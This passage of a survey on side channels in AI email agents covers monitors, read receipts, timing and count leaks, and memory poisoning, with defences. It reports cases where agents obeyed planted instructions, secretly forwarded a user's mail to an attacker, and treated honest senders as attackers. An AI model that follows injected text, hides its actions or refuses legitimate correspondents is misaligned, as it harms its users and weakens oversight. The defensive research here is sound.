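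Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and blocks actions that break the user's limits. They tested it on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Without the monitor, the agents carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 malicious runs. With it, those counts fell to 6 and 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks with the monitor, and a check typically took 24 milliseconds.

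Those results assume a complete record of what the agent has done. When part of the record was missing and the monitor blocked every uncertain case, the agents completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. An owner whose tools don't report everything would have to accept many more interruptions or let some unverified actions through.

### Drafts and action logs

An agent can also save a message as a draft for the user to send. The recipient sees nothing until then, and the user can read the whole message instead of a one-line description. Reviewing a draft takes about as much work as reviewing an approval screen, so the decision times above give a rough idea of how long it takes.

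A draft is private only if nobody else can open it. Other readers of a shared document can already see a suggested edit. If a draft contains a remote image, displaying the draft can also trigger a web request.

A log of tool calls lets the user check what the agent did without relying on its final answer, which a covert attack leaves looking normal. The log helps only if the software that runs the tools writes it and includes each call's arguments. An entry with only the words "offer drafted" would have hidden every disclosure that Dong and colleagues found.

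However, users may not read tool logs, which Dziemian and colleagues consider too long and complex for users to inspect effectively. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that products should highlight important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent used. Reading a log afterwards also can't undo an email the agent has already sent, though it may alert the user before the attacker's next attempt.

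### When a refusal or delay is visible

Outsiders can sometimes tell that an action was blocked. If an assistant normally answers every meeting invitation and one organiser gets no reply, the organiser may infer that something stopped the assistant from answering. The organiser learns more if the assistant declines, because declining sends them a notice.

Waiting for a person to approve an action can add a noticeable delay. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study typically took half a minute with the more detailed screens, and a real user might not see the request for hours. If the owner asks for approval only when a message looks suspicious, the sender can infer from the delay that the message was flagged. Requiring approval for every action of that type removes this difference but means more prompts. An automatic check that takes milliseconds is much harder to notice when it lets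 the action through.

An agent may also react to a refusal by trying another way to reach the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that users currently have trouble telling an agent to abandon a goal rather than just one action. If a user refuses to let the agent send an email and it then posts the same text in a shared document, the refusal has only changed who can see the text.

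## Receipts, timing, counts and errors

Mail and messaging systems automatically send some signals back to the sender. Most show only that software handled the message. Delays, counts and errors can reveal more if the sender can see an event to time or count.

### Email receipts

*Message Disposition Notification* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017), an internet standard also known as RFC 8098, defines the email read receipt. A sender requests a receipt by adding a line to the message's header, and the recipient's mail program may silently ignore the request. Hansen and Melnikov strongly recommend that the program get the user's consent before sending a receipt and send none by default.

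A receipt reports one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning in the standard | What it shows when an agent handles the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | The mail program showed the message to someone reading the mailbox | Possibly that the agent opened it, if the program treats an agent like a person |
| Processed | A rule or a server handled the message without displaying it | That some software handled it, which could be a sorting rule or the agent |
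| Dispatched | The program printed, faxed or forwarded the message | That the message went somewhere, perhaps to the agent |
| Deleted | The program deleted the message, whether or not anyone saw it | That a person or program deleted it |

Receipts, timing, counts and errors do not show what a model did with the text. Even for a human reader, a "displayed" receipt carries "no guarantee that the content has been read or understood".

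The standard allows for mailboxes that have no human user, and "processed" is the closest match for an agent's work. The field that gives the outcome also records whether the action was manual or automatic. But a mail program written for people may not detect that an agent is operating it. If it sends receipts automatically, it may report "displayed" when no person has seen the message, and the sender could infer that the agent had probably retrieved it. An agent that connects to the mail server directly may produce no receipt at all. An owner can check whether an agent's setup sends receipts by requesting one from a test account.

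A receipt can also be sent too early to reveal anything about the agent. In the standard's timeline, automatic processing happens before the program lists the message for the user. A program may send only one receipt per recipient, so if a sorting rule has already triggered it, the agent's later reading doesn't produce another.

A missing receipt is also weak evidence, because the program may have ignored the request or the receipt may have got lost. Hansen and Melnikov also warn that anyone can forge a receipt as easily as an ordinary email.

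Receipts may name the recipient's mail program and operating system, and they show when the program handled the message. Hansen and Melnikov doubt that product names matter much for security, because attackers tend to try every known hole regardless of the version. That reasoning is weaker for prompt injection, because an attack rehearsed on a copy of the agent works best when the copy uses the same model as the target. An agent's owner has little reason to send these details to strangers, and the standard lets the program omit optional fields.

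### Bounces and automatic replies

A bounce normally comes from a mail server that could not deliver the message, so no agent has read it. It is more informative if the server rejects messages because of their content. The sender then learns that a filter blocked the message, and can change the wording and try again. An owner can avoid this by accepting suspicious messages and quarantining them without telling the sender, but then an honest sender whose message is quarantined by mistake doesn't find out either.

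A rule sends an out-of-office reply when a message arrives, whether an agent, a person or nobody reads the message. The reply shows that the mailbox works and often that its owner is away, but it reveals nothing about an agent.

An automatic reply is a fairly safe way to confirm receipt. If the mail system sends every sender the same acknowledgement before the agent reads anything, the sender learns nothing from it about what the model did. If the agent writes the acknowledgement, or the system sends it only after the agent has finished, the sender may learn something from its wording, timing or absence.

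### Delivery receipts in messaging apps

Messaging apps show the progress of a message with small marks. *Careless Whisper* (Gegenhuber, Günther and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three stages. One tick means the app's server has accepted the message, two ticks mean the recipient's device has received and decrypted it, and a read mark means the user has opened it. If an agent operates the account, a read mark may show only that its software retrieved the message.

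WhatsApp, Signal and Threema let people switch off read receipts but not delivery receipts. In WhatsApp and Signal, the sender's app uses delivery receipts to determine when it can discard the encryption keys for a message. These receipts therefore go out even if nobody opens the conversation, and a model plays no part in sending them.

Their timing can still reveal a surprising amount about the device. Gegenhuber and colleagues measured how long WhatsApp receipts took to come back.

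| State of the recipient's device | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| iPhone with the screen off | 2 seconds |
| iPhone with the screen on | 1 second |
| iPhone with WhatsApp open | 0.3 seconds |
| WhatsApp Web in the active Firefox tab | 0.05 seconds |
| WhatsApp Web in a background Firefox tab | 3 seconds |

The researchers needed only an account's phone number to do this, even if the account had never been in contact with them, and the target got no notification. In a trial outside the laboratory, one researcher volunteered as the target. The receipts showed when the volunteer's home computer went offline, when the phone changed networks on the way to work, and when a laptop came online at the office. The volunteer's description of the trip helped the team interpret the data.

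*Hope of Delivery* (Schnitzler, Kohls and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used receipt delays to estimate a recipient's location. After a training phase in which the sender knew the recipient's location, the sender could tell which of three places in the same city the recipient was in more than 80% of the time. In a test on a phone in everyday use, the delays distinguished Wi-Fi from mobile data 74% to 82% of the time, depending on the app.

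Neither study tested an account run by an agent. An agent on a server has no screen and doesn't move around, so its receipts would probably reveal little beyond whether its software was online. WhatsApp and Signal send a separate delivery receipt from each linked device, so an agent linked as an extra device might reveal when it was running, though not what it did with a message. Threema avoids this by sending only one receipt per message.

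Gegenhuber and colleagues recommend withholding receipts from unknown senders, making receipt timing less precise, and having apps reject invalid messages instead of acknowledging them. They reported the problem to both companies in September 2024. The Firefox leak appeared to be fixed by that November, but heise's *WhatsApp and Signal* reported in December 2025 that outsiders could still exploit receipt timing in both apps. WhatsApp has a setting that blocks messages from unknown accounts once they exceed a limit, but the company wouldn't tell heise what the limit was. Signal's developers suggested making an account impossible to find by phone number, so that only people who know its username can write to it. For an agent's account, this would also let fewer strangers attempt an injection.

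### A delay needs an event

An outsider can time an agent only by timing an event they can see, such as a receipt, a web request or a reply to an invitation. If the agent reads a message and does nothing visible from outside, the sender has no end point for the measurement. A defence that removes a visible event therefore also removes the timing information it would have given.

When there is an event, the delay that the sender sees is a sum:

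$$D = W + P + V$$

Here $W$ is the wait before the agent reads the message, $P$ is the time the agent and its filters take, and $V$ is the time before the effect becomes visible. A sender who wants to know whether a filter flagged the message needs to estimate $P$, but $W$ and $V$ make it harder to measure.

Scheduled reading, like HackMyClaw's hourly and three-hourly batches, makes $W$ large and variable. Suppose that an agent reads its mail once every $L$ seconds, that the sender doesn't know the schedule, and that a flagged message takes $d$ seconds longer than an ordinary one. If nothing else varies, the total delay for an ordinary message is equally likely to be anywhere in a range $L$ seconds wide, and the range for a flagged message starts and ends $d$ seconds later. Most possible delays fall in both ranges and tell the sender nothing. Only a delay outside the overlap settles the question,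 and that happens with probability $d/L$. If the sender considers the two cases equally likely, one visible event therefore carries

$$I = \frac{d}{L}$$

bits. With hourly reading and a difference of 30 seconds, this is about 0.008 bit, and with three-hour batches it is about 0.003. An agent that read each message immediately, with little other variation, could give away nearly a full bit.

The protection is weaker if a sender knows when the agent reads its mail, because the wait is then predictable. An owner can counter this by scheduling the agent's outward actions as well as its reading. If the software holds every outgoing email until a quarter past the hour, a recipient can't tell whether the agent finished at two minutes past or at ten. But urgent messages have to wait, and a recipient can still notice when a task misses a release time, because its email arrives late.

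### Cache timing and *Mirage*

Most timing research on language models concerns people who query a model and time its answers. A model first processes the whole prompt and then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Providers can store the intermediate results from processing a prompt. If a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, the server reuses them and the answer starts sooner.

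*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports that reusing a cached opening often reduces the delay by up to 73%. On a service whose customers share a cache, an attacker can submit guesses about another customer's prompt and see which ones start quickly.

The usual defence gives each customer a separate cache, which loses much of the benefit of caching. Defences of this kind raised the typical wait for ordinary users by roughly 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load. *Mirage* instead counts how many different continuations people try after the same sensitive opening. An attacker guessing a secret has to try many, because each attempt reveals at most a few bits. Once the count passes a limit, the server delays its answers so that their timing looks like that of answers to uncached prompts. It delays every later token by the same amount as the first, because delaying only the first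 would cause a tell-tale burst of tokens. The processor works on other requests during the delay.

In tests on 500 samples and three model families, this method reduced three published attacks to roughly the success rate of random guessing. Guesses made before the count reaches the limit still leak information, so the method works only if the limit is lower than the number of guesses an attacker needs.

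*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys two other kinds of timing attack on chatbots. Many services speed up answers by having a small model draft several tokens for the main model to check. Predictable text is generated faster because the main model accepts more of the draft. An attacker who measures the speed may be able to infer the topic of a conversation. In the second kind, an attacker who watches the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot can estimate the length of each token from packet sizes and timing, then use the lengths to reconstruct text.

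### Why these results don't carry over to a silent agent

The attackers in *Mirage* are ordinary customers who choose their own prompts, send as many as they like and time every answer. A stranger writing to a silent agent chooses only part of the prompt and receives no answer. The packet attack requires the attacker to observe network traffic, which an email sender normally can't do.

The position of the message in the prompt also matters, because a cached prompt speeds up a new one only if the two match from the first token onward. An agent's prompt normally starts with its standing instructions and the user's request, so a stranger's email comes after text that the stranger can't choose. The stranger therefore can't test a guess in the usual way.

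Time saved by the cache would also be hard to detect among the other delays. If the agent reads hourly, a difference of half a second, for example, would carry about 0.0001 bit by the formula above, even if the model and the network added no variation.

An agent that never replies to email can still be attacked through its provider's shared cache. Yan and Zhang list proprietary agent prompts among the secrets that such a cache may hold. Another customer of the same provider could try to guess a prompt by timing their own queries, without emailing the agent. The provider is in the best position to fix this.

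### Recognising agents by their pace

Timing has also helped observers tell agents from people. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) ran decoy servers, known as honeypots, to attract attackers and look for AI agents among them. In their preliminary tests, agents based on GPT-4o typically responded within 1.7 seconds, while humans needed several seconds to read and type. Over about three months, the honeypots recorded 8,130,731 attempts, eight of them possibly from AI agents.

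Response time could rule out people but couldn't separate an agent from a simple script, because most ordinary bots also responded within 1.7 seconds. To tell agents from scripts, Reworr and Volkov planted instructions that an attacker would have to understand to follow. One visitor followed them but often paused for more than ten seconds, and the researchers suspect it was a human. The 1.7-second threshold is dated, since a current model that reasons at length may take longer.

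*aCAPTCHA* (2026) uses the same idea to admit agents and keep people out. It estimates that a person would need at least 148 seconds for each round of a reading test, assuming 136 seconds to read the text, 11 to type the answer and a fraction of a second to react. The agents' times are real, but the human times come from a simulation.

These results suggest that a silent agent would reveal that software handles the mailbox if it took a visible action within seconds of a message's arrival. Reading messages in batches would conceal this. An attacker who learns that an agent is present still doesn't know whether it obeyed.

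In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model itself. They used a script in the page to log each click, scroll and keypress made by 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon, then trained a classifier to name the model. They scored the classifier with F1, which combines missed and mistaken identifications into a number from 0 to 1. Random guessing would score about 0.07.

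The paper's headline figure of 96% is the best result for a single model on one set of tasks. Averaged over all models and tasks, the score was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.75 for complete visits. Timing was the strongest clue, particularly how much an agent's pauses varied.

A classifier trained on one harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) did little better than chance on another. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), which compared six web agents, also found that request timing depended more on the agent system's design than on the type of agent. An observer may therefore be measuring the surrounding software as much as the model.

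Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a site owner who identifies the model behind an agent can choose attacks known to work on it. But their method needs an agent that browses interactively and produces dozens of events. An email assistant that fetches one page as plain text wouldn't run scripts or click anything.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying a silent agent, but it reverses the roles. Defenders try to identify the agent attacking their server, and they can see only the effects of its actions. They look at how long the agent's software, or harness, waits before abandoning a slow command, whether it makes several tool calls at once, and whether it hides passwords from the model. These signs identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. Combining the agent's writing style with the name it gave for its own model identified the right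 model out of 15 about 90% of the time.

Pasquini and colleagues also define how much one kind of interaction $g$ helps to tell agents apart:

$$\delta(g) = \mathbb{E}_{c \neq c'}\left[\mathrm{TV}\left(g(A_c), g(A_{c'})\right)\right]$$

Here $g(A_c)$ is the probability distribution of the inputs that an agent with set-up $c$ supplies. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 if two set-ups supply the same inputs equally often and 1 if their inputs never overlap. The formula averages this distance over pairs of different set-ups. A visit to a home page scores low because most agents do it in much the same way, while a form that asks for free text scores high.

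This is useful to the owner of a silent agent because an agent that writes its own text into outside forms gives observers much more to compare than one that fills in fixed fields. The honeypot's accuracy would probably not carry over to an inbox. The honeypot's owners design the services the agent tries to use and see many requests, whereas an email sender may see one effect or none.

These studies show that timing can identify software under favourable conditions. None measures how much a sender could learn by timing the outward effects of an inbox agent that never replies.

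### Counting requests

An agent can leak a private number even when no single request contains private data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) discusses this problem in CaMeL, a defence that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the labels before every tool call.

If a plan fetches the same harmless web page once for each unpaid invoice, the site's owner can learn how many invoices are unpaid by counting the requests in the log. Every request passes the check because its address contains nothing about the invoices.

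A count can reveal far more than a yes-or-no signal. If the private number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, an exact count reveals its full 9.97 bits. Tallam and Miller suggest capping the number of repetitions. With a cap of ten requests, the outsider would see ten requests in 99% of cases, and the count would reveal only about 0.11 bits on average. The cap would also stop the agent from finishing the task in nearly all of those cases, so a cap suits loops that should normally be short.

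They also suggest combining the repeated calls into one. The agent still does all the work, and the count stays hidden as long as the combined request doesn't get longer with each item. An outsider can still learn whether the list was empty if the agent sends nothing when it is. When a loop depends on confidential data, Tallam and Miller would block any action in it that changes something, or ask the user first.

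### Errors as answers

If an agent's plan returns an error only when a private value meets some condition, anyone who can see whether the plan fails learns whether the condition holds. Blind SQL injection relies on the same principle. Tallam and Miller put the leak at one bit per run, but that is the maximum, and a rare error leaks much less on average.

They recommend replacing exceptions, which interrupt a program, with an ordinary result that records success or failure. The program can then follow the same steps in either case. For an agent, this means a failed lookup should not change which outside requests follow or when.

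Often the simplest measure is to keep errors away from the sender. A failure that appears only in the owner's log is no use to an outsider, but an automatic notice telling the sender that an attachment was unreadable shows how far the agent got. The read-receipt standard also has a field for error messages, and an automated mailbox that fills it in sends the details to the person who requested the receipt. Software that processes mail in batches should handle each message separately, because otherwise one bad message can stop the whole batch, and several senders may notice.

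Tallam and Miller claim that these side-channel measures can suppress the most practical leaks, but they tested none of them. Their references are also unreliable, and even the entry for CaMeL names an unrelated paper about poisoning a model's training data. The basic mechanism doesn't depend on those references, because a visible count obviously reveals the number that determined it. The paper doesn't address how often real agents leak in this way.

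### Random delays and padding

Adding a random delay is easy, but attackers can reduce its effect by repeating their measurements. Schnitzler and colleagues simulated random delays in delivery receipts and found that delays of up to about six seconds were enough to make locations indistinguishable in their data. Even one or two seconds helped. Gegenhuber and colleagues also expect that noise would "easily prevent tracking".

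Random delays probably won't hide timing differences from a sender who can trigger an unlimited number of receipts. A random delay of zero to six seconds has a standard deviation of about 1.7 seconds, but the average of 100 such delays has a standard deviation of only about 0.17 seconds. The one-second difference between an iPhone with its screen on and one with its screen off would then be detectable again. Random delays work better when combined with a limit on how many messages a stranger can send.

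Random delays fail if other clues remain. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added them between browsing agents' actions, their original classifier became much less accurate. After they retrained it on the delayed visits, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on where and what the agents clicked.

Padding makes every case take the same time, so an attacker can't uncover a difference by averaging many measurements. Tallam and Miller recommend padding sensitive operations to their longest possible running time, as cryptographic software does. That works for a calculation that takes microseconds, but an agent may have to wait until the next morning for a user to approve an action. An owner will usually have to choose a shorter limit and accept that some tasks overrun it. If 1% do, the overruns reveal at most about 0.08 bit per message, as long as the software releases everything else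 at the same fixed time.

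## Changed behaviour toward later messages

An agent that keeps anything from one message may treat the next one differently. If the sender can see the difference, they learn something about what happened to the first message, even if that message had no visible effect when it arrived.

### What an agent keeps between messages

An agent that reads twenty emails in one session still has the first nineteen in its context when it reaches the last. This context disappears when the session ends, but many agents also save notes to files or a database. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) divides OpenClaw's saved state into knowledge (facts and preferences), identity (its character and operating rules) and capability (skills, which can include programs).

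State outside the agent can also affect how later messages are handled. Mail systems track the reputation of sending addresses and servers, and the agent's owner may update a filter after noticing an attack.

| State | How one message can change it | What it affects later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The text stays in the agent's context | Other messages in the same session |
| Memory files | The agent saves a note about the message | Any session that loads the note |
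| Instructions and skills | The agent edits a rule or a program | Every task that uses it |
| Sender reputation | The mail system changes a score | Mail from the same address or server |
| Filters | The owner or a supplier adds a pattern | Similar messages from anyone |

An agent can save content from a message without being told to. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways agents write to memory: following an explicit instruction to save something, following a standing policy of keeping whatever seems useful, condensing a long conversation into a summary, and turning a finished task into a reusable procedure. In all but the first, the model itself selects what to keep.

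### When a change becomes a signal

Suppose an agent notes in its memory that a sender is a trusted supplier. The sender can't see the note, but can infer that something changed if the agent starts accepting meeting invitations it used to leave unanswered. If the agent only moves the sender's mail higher in its owner's daily summary, no outsider can tell. A later message therefore reveals the change only if it causes something the sender can observe, such as a reply to an invitation or a web request.

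The attacker also needs to know how the agent would have handled the second message without the first, because other people's mail, an edit by the owner or a new model version could also explain a difference. Repeating the same message and averaging the results works for most noisy signals, but if the agent remembers earlier messages, each repetition may change the state the attacker is trying to measure.

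### The IronCore Labs case

In *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*, Walsh describes an attack on an OpenClaw assistant running GPT-5.4 in April 2026. Walsh, who works for the security vendor IronCore Labs, played both attacker and victim.

Direct injection attempts by email failed. OpenClaw marked incoming mail as untrusted, and the agent flagged many of the messages to the user as injections. But it saved some of the suspicious content to its memory without the warnings. It later treated some of this content as trusted and forwarded the user's new mail to the attacker without telling the user.

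At one stage, the agent was trying to do what the attacker wanted and failing. Walsh discovered this by reading the agent's logs, "something a real attacker wouldn't be able to do".

An attacker without the logs would have seen only an empty inbox, and could not have told whether the agent had ignored the instructions, failed to save the false information, or tried to obey and hit a technical error. An attacker who guessed wrong could have abandoned an attack that was close to working. Walsh describes no run without the logs, so it is unclear whether a real attacker would have succeeded, and after how many attempts.

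The case is good evidence that content an agent has already flagged can steer it later. It provides no success rate, because it is one vendor's test of one product. Walsh had not yet tested other agents but suspected that they have the same weakness.

A real victim might have noticed the attack, since the agent reported each suspicious email in its hourly summaries. Walsh, playing the victim, deleted the emails because the agent seemed to have dealt with them properly, but this didn't remove the notes from the agent's memory.

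### How often memory poisoning works

Memory poisoning means planting false or harmful content in an agent's memory. The loss of warnings that Walsh saw seems to be common. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tested 49 combinations of a model and a method for condensing memories. In 48 of them, the condensed memories no longer showed which sources had the authority to instruct the agent. The remaining combination saved none of the test claims from unauthorised sources, so it could not mislabel any.

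Estimates of how often poisoning succeeds vary widely. Dash and colleagues (ICML 2026 workshop) tested two agents, both running GPT-OSS-120B. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested five agents on four models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, sent single emails to agents on several models, including newer ones. The table gives their results for scheduled runs, in which the agent checks its mail without the user asking.

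| Study | Agent | Agent saved the content | Content later affected the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw, GPT-OSS-120B | 34% | 17% of saved cases |
| Dash and colleagues | Hermes, GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 65% of saved cases |
| Torres and colleagues | Average of all agents | About 98% | About 60% |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 96% | 88% of all cases |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 71% of all cases |

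Dash and colleagues attribute Hermes's higher rates to the agent's design. They say Hermes has a looser policy on what to save and loads its saved memories at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to.

Their figures also show roughly how little an attacker learns from seeing no effect. When each type of attack is weighted equally, poisoning affected a later session in about 5% of OpenClaw cases and 43% of Hermes cases. If an attacker could see every such effect and saw none, the probability that the agent had saved the poisoned content would fall only from 34% to 31% for OpenClaw and from 67% to 42% for Hermes. A real attacker would see only some of the effects and so would learn less.

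The study by Zhang and colleagues is the most relevant to the question that Walsh's logs leave open. Their attacker sent one email, received no feedback from the target and didn't know which model the target used. Instead, the attacker trained on a local imitation of such an agent, where it could see everything. Against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases, where success meant that the agent saved the false memory, didn't reveal this to the user and later acted on it. Five kinds of handwritten attack never worked on the same agent, which fits Walsh's early failures against the same model.

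Results on the imitation agent correlated with results on the real agents at 0.84, so this attacker could largely do without the target's logs. But they still wouldn't know which emails had worked until some later action became visible.

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) report that outside content rarely got Claude Code or Codex to overwrite trusted files. This counter-evidence is weaker than it sounds because they tried such attacks only in an initial exploration and give no success rate. Another reason is that they studied instruction and knowledge files that a user typically writes and maintains, which an agent may protect more carefully than its own running notes.

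Their main experiments began with the harmful text already in the files, and success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model and the attacker's goal. Claude Opus 4.7 never obeyed a planted rule to expose a private key. In all ten trials it flagged the rule as unsafe but left it in the file, where a weaker model could follow it in a later session. *MemPoison* (2026) also started from poisoned memories and found that ten undefended agents shifted their answers towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases.

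Microsoft Copilot has had this weakness. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes a flaw that let a web page plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory of a user when Copilot summarised the page. Varonis found the flaw partly by questioning Copilot, which explained why it refused each request. Anyone with an account could get such explanations, even if the victim's assistant never answered strangers. Microsoft learned of the flaw in December 2025 and fixed it in August 2026, and Varonis found no evidence of abuse.

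### Agents that grow suspicious

Repeated attacks can also make an agent more cautious, as they did in HackMyClaw. According to *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, the agent told someone who had congratulated it that this "could be an attempt to build rapport". An honest customer who writes after a wave of attacks may therefore get no response, and the owner may not find out.

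Gadgil and colleagues measured something similar by varying the order of two attacks. When a planted request to install an unsafe software package came first, Opus 4.7 complied in 70% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 50%. When the much more blatant private-key attack came first, neither model installed the package in any trial. Each condition had only ten trials, so the rates are rough, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why both rates fell to zero.

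The models may have become cautious for different reasons. GPT-5.5 often replaced the private-key rule with its own security rule, which later sessions loaded. Opus left the malicious rule in place, so it may simply have been reacting to an obvious attack that was still visible.

A successful attack can make an agent more likely to obey the same request later. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the private-key rule in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second sessions. Gadgil and colleagues think the code it wrote in the first session made the request look normal in the second.

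A clumsy test message can make the agent more suspicious of later, better ones, which makes feedback less useful to an attacker. That suspicion is also a signal if outsiders can see it. HackMyClaw had a public log, but someone writing to an ordinary inbox would notice the suspicion only if the agent stopped doing something they could normally see.

The website ToolHalla reports that Irarrázaval eventually ran each email in a fresh context, so that obvious attacks no longer affected the handling of other mail. But an agent with no memory treats the twentieth variation of an attack from one sender like the first. Software outside the model can count each sender's messages instead, without exposing the model to their text.

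### Labels of origin

Labelling each piece of information with its source could prevent the kind of failure Walsh described, but only if the label survives summarising. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls source information "usually the first casualty of consolidation", because a summary merges material from many sources into one text that doesn't record them. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that summarising should never give information more authority than its source had. An agent would then treat a summary of a stranger's email as a stranger's claim, even if the summary sounded official.

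In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) of the security vendor Pixee tested this problem in nine open-source coding agents that summarise long conversations to free up space. Five of the agents turn the whole conversation into plain text before summarising it, and outside content passed as the user's own words in 87% to 100% of tests on them. The other four keep the source of each message in a separate field, and the same attack never worked on them.

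In the vulnerable agents, the surrounding software discards the record of where text came from before the model sees it, so better prompts can't restore it. A warning in the prompt stopped only 13% to 25% of cases. A program that compared the summary with what the user had written caught 77% and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content. Keeping sources separate from the start is a more complete fix. Even without that separation, an agent with a full context ran the attacker's commands in only roughly 20% to 40% of tests.

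*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) carries labels through several rounds of summarising. It estimates how strongly each saved note influenced the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, and passes on an "untrusted" label if the influence exceeds a threshold. The agent may still recall an untrusted note, but the software blocks any sensitive action that depends on it, which also removes many of the effects an outsider could see.

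The threshold is hard to set. In one of their simulations, the estimated influence at step $K$ was

$$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}$$

With a threshold of 0.3, the label would last four steps, since $w_4$ is about 0.31, and disappear at the fifth, where $w_5$ is about 0.22. A lower threshold keeps the label longer but will probably also attach it to more harmless notes.

The system blocked every attack in Ouyang and Hou's fixed set of tests. They did not test it against attackers who probe the defence and adapt to it, leaving that for future work. A silent agent with a side channel could face such an attacker.

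Filters that look for injections are a poor substitute for labels. Dash and colleagues tested four filters, and the best caught 84% of poisoning attempts with explicit signs of manipulation but only 42.5% of those written as ordinary facts or records. Retraining or adapting the filters helped little. A false statement about who owns an email address contains nothing suspicious in itself, so detecting it requires knowing the source or checking with the owner.

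### Approval and read-only files

Walsh recommends that software hold new memories until the user approves them. One advantage of this review is that users can often see at once that a claim about their own life is false, while a model cannot check it.

Wang, Tu and colleagues instructed an agent on a live OpenClaw system to wait for its owner's approval before changing its knowledge or identity files. Averaged over four models, the share of malicious changes that went through fell from 87% to 5%. The share of legitimate changes that went through fell from 100% to about 6%, so the agents hardly distinguished between good and bad requests. The owner would have to decide on nearly every change, and would approve some malicious ones by mistake, as the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did with malicious actions.

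The instruction also works only if the model follows it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still made 17% of the malicious changes. File permissions don't depend on the model's compliance. An owner can make the agent's standing instructions, scripts and skills read-only, and edit them personally when necessary. This is little trouble if the files rarely change, but it doesn't work for running notes, which the agent has to update.

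Read-only settings also need to cover more than memory. In Walsh's case, the attack altered a script the agent used for routine work, so clearing the memory files alone would not have stopped the forwarding. Walsh advises keeping these files under version control, which lets an owner see what changed since the last review and restore an earlier copy.

Asking the agent to report its actions is a less demanding defence. Zhang and colleagues added such a request to the user's prompt, and the success rate of their attack on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75% to 1.8% in runs that the user started. But the agent still saved the false memory in 68% of cases. The attack failed mainly because the agent's answer revealed it, so the owner would still have to read the answer and delete the entry. In a scheduled run, there may be nobody to read it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Claude Code SDK, 20% of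 attacks still worked and stayed hidden.

### Separate state for each sender

Current products separate memory by customer. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Claude tie memories to the user's account, and that Mem0, a memory service for agents, uses identifiers for the user, agent, session and app. None of these methods separates memories by which stranger wrote to the user, so a memory saved from one sender's email can affect how the agent handles another sender's.

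Developers could also separate senders' data in an agent's memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which dividing the memory store, filtering by owner or checking ownership on retrieval could each stop one user's data from reaching another. None of those experiments separated senders who write to the same inbox, so it is an inference that this would help protect a silent agent.

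Keeping separate state for each sender would protect honest senders from suspicion caused by other people's attacks. It would also limit poisoning to the agent's dealings with the attacker, provided that the agent didn't use the sender's notes for other tasks. But an attacker can write from several addresses, as Walsh did. A sender would also still see how their first message had changed the handling of their second, perhaps more clearly, because other people's mail would no longer affect the result.

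The separation has drawbacks. An agent that can't combine notes from two colleagues may miss that they are discussing the same meeting. Strangers can also fill the storage space used for notes. In *Agents of Chaos*, an outsider asked agents to remember every conversation, and the agents kept files for this person that grew over time, without telling their owner. A size limit and an expiry date for each sender's notes would contain this growth and limit how long one message could influence later ones.

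## Which channels to close, and at what cost

Closing channels one at a time works only if the owner has found them all. Broader defences restrict many channels at once by limiting what an agent can contact, what it can do after reading a stranger's message, or how many messages a stranger can send. Each makes the agent somewhat slower or less useful.

### Noninterference

The strictest standard for a silent agent is noninterference, which means that varying a protected input does not affect what outsiders can observe. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, describes noninterference in similar terms.

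Let $O(m, s)$ be everything an outsider can observe after sending message $m$ to an agent whose user has private data $s$. Noninterference requires

$$O(m, s) = O(m, s')$$

for every message $m$ and every pair of possible data sets $s$ and $s'$. Because a language model's output is partly random, the two sides need only have the same probability distribution. The outsider then learns zero bits about the data.

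Useful agents rarely meet this standard. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times. The assistant does what the user wants, but it fails the standard because its answers depend on a private calendar. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) consider noninterference too restrictive for agents because it would in effect forbid any action with publicly visible results after any step that might have read private data.

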